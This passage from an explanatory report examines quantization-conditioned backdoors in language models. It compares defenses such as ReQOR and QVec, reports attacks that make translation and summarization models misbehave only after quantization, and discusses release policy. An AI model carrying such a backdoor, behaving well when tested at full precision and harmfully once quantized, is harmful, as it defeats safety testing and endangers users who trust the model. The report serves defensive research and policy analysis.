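Seo and colleagues then compared ReQOR with the other defenses on four models, three planted behaviors and three earlier attacks (the 2024 method, Q-Misalign and adversarial contrastive learning). They averaged the results for each of the 36 combinations over the zero-shot formats. The second column of the table shows each defense's worst result among the 36. The third shows the change in average MMLU score relative to the undefended quantized models, from the worst-affected model to the best. The last column shows average attack success in the eight setups where the outlier attack worked.

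| Defense | Highest attack success, earlier attacks | Change in MMLU, points | Average success, outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68.17% |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 47.56% | +0.5 to +2.7 | – |
| Noise, 0.001 | 10.89% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.67% |
| FlipGuard | 33.11% | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| QVec | 6.22% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.58% |
| QuantGuard | 63.00% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.42% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.78% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.92% |
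| ReQOR, all directions | 11.34% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.33% |

Noise of 0.001 stops the earlier attacks about as well as ReQOR does, though it slightly reduces general knowledge. QuantGuard's 63% comes from a single combination, and in the other 35 it left less than 4%. QVec's severe side effects may be partly due to the test, because Seo and colleagues used the same α for every model instead of tuning it as Yang and colleagues do. Seo and colleagues also fixed FlipGuard's setting. This was reasonable for a defender who can't measure the attack, but both methods might do better with tuning.

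The defenses differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. In the toy example, the attack left only −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 as possible values. A weight of 0.5 then rounds to 0, and noise of 0.001 can't move it near the boundary at 2. Rounding it up instead would give 4, which is even further from 0.5. Defenses that only choose among the allowed values have no good option. ReQOR still works because its add-on can supply values that the quantized format lacks.

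The 32-direction repair raised the quantized models' average memory use by about 3%, from 2.81 GiB to 2.90 GiB. Restoring all the directions raised it to 4.90 GiB. The same models took 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for the full repair could therefore run the 16-bit model and avoid quantization. The 32-direction version is the practical one, and it left 6.92% of the outlier attack's success.

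No one has yet tested ReQOR against an attack designed to evade it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might keep the differences small on harmless prompts, where ReQOR checks for them. Their main experiments used only small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and zero-shot quantization formats. Adding noise is still the best-tested repair for the GGUF k-quants that most local users run.

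### Relying on the full-precision model

EFRAP, QuantGuard, QVec and ReQOR all use the full-precision model as their reference for good behavior, as does Q-resafe, which repairs accidental damage. This assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, which is true in a successful quantization-conditioned backdoor because the attacker has made it do so.

Making a quantized model behave more like its full-precision version does not make it safe if the full-precision version is itself malicious. Seo and colleagues left out one 8-bit test on Gemma-2-2B because the attacked model already complied with 66.67% of harmful requests before quantization. Yang and colleagues likewise say that QVec does not guarantee protection against ordinary backdoors that are active at full precision. They also exclude cases where an attacker has tampered with the quantization software. Defenders therefore have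 to test the full-precision model too, although passing that test is no evidence that the quantized version is safe.

These repairs also require the full-precision weights, at least while someone prepares the quantized copy, so people who download a finished 4-bit file can't apply them to it. They can test the file or make a repaired copy from the full-precision release.

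## What the result implies for releasing model weights

A developer who tests a model and then publishes its weights is making a judgment about copies that other people will run. The argument against relying on such a test has four premises:

1. Developers test open-weight models in the precision in which they publish them.
2. Many people run versions that someone else quantized later.
3. Good behavior at full precision doesn't guarantee good behavior after quantization.
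4. Nobody can recall published weights.

If the first three hold, passing a safety test does not show that the version of the model people are using is safe. The fourth makes this more serious, because a developer who discovers a problem after release can't withdraw the faulty copies.

### How well the premises hold

There is little published evidence about which versions developers test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported testing the effects of tampering with the weights, and those tests used fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may run tests they don't report. Dardini and colleagues' argument applies to any organization that tests a full-precision model, quantizes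 it and doesn't repeat the tests, but they don't assume that every organization works this way.

The use of quantized copies is better documented. In a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. The true share of use could be higher, because these figures miss people who download full-precision weights and quantize them while loading. Download counts are also only a rough measure of use. Automated software inflates them, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), while a company that downloads a model once and runs its own copy adds only one download, however much it uses the model.

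Quantized copies of the same model also differ from one another. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Sixty-one of the 100 most popular language models were available from at least two independent publishers. In 738 cases, several publishers offered the same model with the same type of quantization, and in 724 of those, no two files were identical.

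Some differences are trivial, such as the order of descriptive data in the file. Others affect the weights, because publishers use different calibration text or store some parts of the model at a different precision. When Wang and Buyya compared 42 pairs of files in one-megabyte chunks, at least 90% of the chunks matched in 19 pairs, but no more than 42% matched in the other 23. A test of one publisher's Q4_K_M file is therefore some evidence about another publisher's, but doesn't guarantee that the other file would get the same result.

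The third premise rests on experiments and on the proof by Dardini and colleagues that models with the same quantized copy can behave differently. If Q(M) is the quantized copy of a model M, the full-precision models that share it form the set

E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}

which they call, somewhat confusingly, a "quantization behavioral equivalence class". Someone who tests only the full-precision weights examines one member of the set, while the user runs Q(M).

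In the friend-and-enemy translation experiment, NF4 quantization made Meta's NLLB-200 swap 82.27% of the terms and Meta's M2M100 swap 85.02%, up from zero at full precision. At 8 bits, the figures were 55.96% and 83.32%. At full precision, the attacked systems lost 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, which a strict buyer might notice. The results come from single runs on models with about a billion parameters.

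Dardini and colleagues then prepared both systems to misbehave only under 8-bit quantization, and also tried three 4-bit methods on them. The table shows the share of terms swapped.

| System | 8 bits (the target) | NF4 | FP4 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Testing NLLB-200 only in FP4 would have shown a 5% error rate and missed the 46% rate in NF4, although both formats use 4 bits. Switching formats is not a dependable defense either. A change to the retraining step raised NLLB-200's error rate in NF4 to 71.8%, though it barely affected M2M100.

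Developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw.

Quantization makes a released model even harder to withdraw. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Other people had repackaged each model in compressed formats 2.4 times on average, and one account's 192 models had roughly 1,800 compressed copies. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place on other accounts and sometimes on other sites. The same would presumably happen with a popular model that had a hidden backdoor.

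### What the premises support

People could draw three conclusions from this argument: that someone should test the versions of a model that people use, that publishers and re-uploaders should be accountable for the harm their files cause, and that developers and governments should restrict the release of weights. The premises support some of these much more strongly than others.

These findings most directly support testing the quantized model, because a full-precision test can miss behavior that appears only after quantization. Dardini and colleagues note that such a test would have exposed the planted behavior in every one of their experiments. Some behavior, however, is visible only when the quantized model's output is compared with the full-precision model's. The researchers also attacked two models that summarized political material, and a classifier rated the summaries as further to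 the right after quantization than at full precision, by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because developers can't recall weights once they release them, the best time to run these tests is before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider the whole range of versions that other people might make, instead of a single model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. A developer can test the popular formats before release, but not a file that someone else later makes with different calibration text. Testing that file is up to whoever makes, hosts or downloads it.

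Holding people responsible requires a further judgment about who should bear the consequences of a failure. That judgment is easy for someone who deliberately publishes a backdoored model, though that person is hard to find. It is harder for a volunteer who converts the model in good faith and uploads the result, because the volunteer did not know about the backdoor but was the first person who could have tested the file that caused the harm.

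According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties in the EU once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. People who quantize a model are trying to preserve what it can do, so most volunteers who re-upload quantized models would probably fall outside the rule. It is less clear whether an accidentally activated backdoor would count as a significant change.

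Tse and colleagues also say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is simpler in one respect, because the publisher made the harmful modification before release.

Enforcement would depend on tracing files, which quantization also makes harder. Developers can watermark a model so that others can recognize its output, but Casper and colleagues report that quantization can make the watermarks undetectable. A modest disclosure duty might work better than liability. Re-uploaders could state which weights, software and settings they used, so that others can repeat the conversion, and which tests they ran on the result.

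The argument gives the least support to restricting release, because it identifies a gap in testing that more testing can narrow. Justifying restriction requires evidence that a model would remain too dangerous even after someone had tested every common version, and that evidence usually concerns deliberate misuse. In outside tests, the best tamper-resistant safeguards have withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

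A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposes outlawing dangerous open-weight models that have failed safety assessments. If assessors tested only the published weights, such a law would miss quantization-conditioned backdoors, because the attacker trains the full-precision model to pass. The law would therefore have to specify which versions of a model to assess, but the quantization results don't settle whether to have such a law.

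These findings strengthen the case for releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated it first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A delay like this gives a developer time to test the common quantized formats while it can still correct the model.

### Objections

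The attack needs a malicious publisher, so it is a much greater concern with an upload from an unknown account than with a release from an established laboratory, which has little reason to plant a backdoor in its own model. The laboratory still has to check for accidental damage from quantization.

Many people, however, don't get their models directly from a laboratory. Longpre and colleagues found that models published by unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of downloads of newly created models in the year to August 2025. Most of these publishers are presumably honest, but someone choosing among their models has little besides benchmark scores to judge them by, and the attack can leave those scores almost unchanged.

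An attacker who uploads a finished 4-bit file doesn't need to exploit rounding, because they can put malicious weights in the file directly. The technique is useful only where someone vets the full-precision model and then trusts the quantized copies made from it. The experiments don't establish how often anyone attempts this. Dardini and colleagues say theirs show only that the attack is feasible under controlled conditions.

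The attack also doesn't help the people who most worry critics of open weights, those who want harmful output. They can already fine-tune the safeguards away, or download one of the thousands of models that others have fine-tuned for the purpose. This is the main reason the attack adds little to the case for restricting the release of weights.

Quantization does help such people in another way, by letting capable models run on cheap hardware. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and other harmful campaigns, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer machines. But this help comes from compression working as intended, and does not depend on a quantization backdoor.

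The backdoor harms honest users and those who depend on them. A programmer who unknowingly ships insecure code exposes their customers, and a mistranslated warning can endanger soldiers who had no say in choosing the model. This problem resembles a compromised software package much more than it resembles misuse. The usual response is to check the supplier and the delivered file, and few people conclude that programmers should stop publishing software.

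Supporters of open weights can also point out that openness lets outsiders investigate these problems by quantizing a model in every available format and comparing the results. A closed provider can also quantize the model it serves, but its customers can't inspect the weights or run the original and quantized versions side by side.

A closed provider still has some advantages, because it knows which version of a model it is serving and can test that version and replace it if something goes wrong. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but nobody is required to. Tse and colleagues caution that outside scrutiny helps only if those involved have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

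Developers can narrow the gap between the model people test and the model people run by publishing in low precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights in a 4-bit format, so anyone who tests the published model tests the 4-bit version that many people will run. This helps only people who use the weights as published, because converting them to another format can round them again. It also depends on the publisher's cooperation, and an attacker can keep publishing at 16 bits.

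### How policy documents treat quantization

The attack appears in the policy literature on open weights as one item in a list. Casper and colleagues include quantization, citing the 2024 paper by Egashira and colleagues, among several kinds of modification that can impair a model's safety. The others include pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models, and training one model on another's output. They add that researchers have yet to test these methods against models trained to resist tampering. Tse and colleagues include quantization in a similar list of changes that a developer's worst-case analysis should cover, citing Casper and colleagues rather than the Egashira paper.

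Both documents list quantization as a form of tampering, something people do to a model after its developer has released it. The worst-case tests they recommend measure how much harm a determined user could cause with the weights. In the ETH attack, the publisher is the adversary and the user is the victim. Their advice would help a developer find out whether quantization weakens its own model's refusals, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a model published by a stranger.

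Other policy documents also focus on what happens after an honest release. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024 that people with direct access to a model's weights can remove its safety features. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that people can modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight, and calls the available protections immature. Its examples are image generators adapted to produce child sexual abuse material and models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

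There is also no common release standard that governments could amend to require tests of quantized versions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

Hosting sites could compare quantized models with the originals themselves, without relying on the publisher's word. A site such as Hugging Face often holds both the full-precision release and many of the quantized copies people have made from it. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites as the place where oversight of open-weight models happens in practice.
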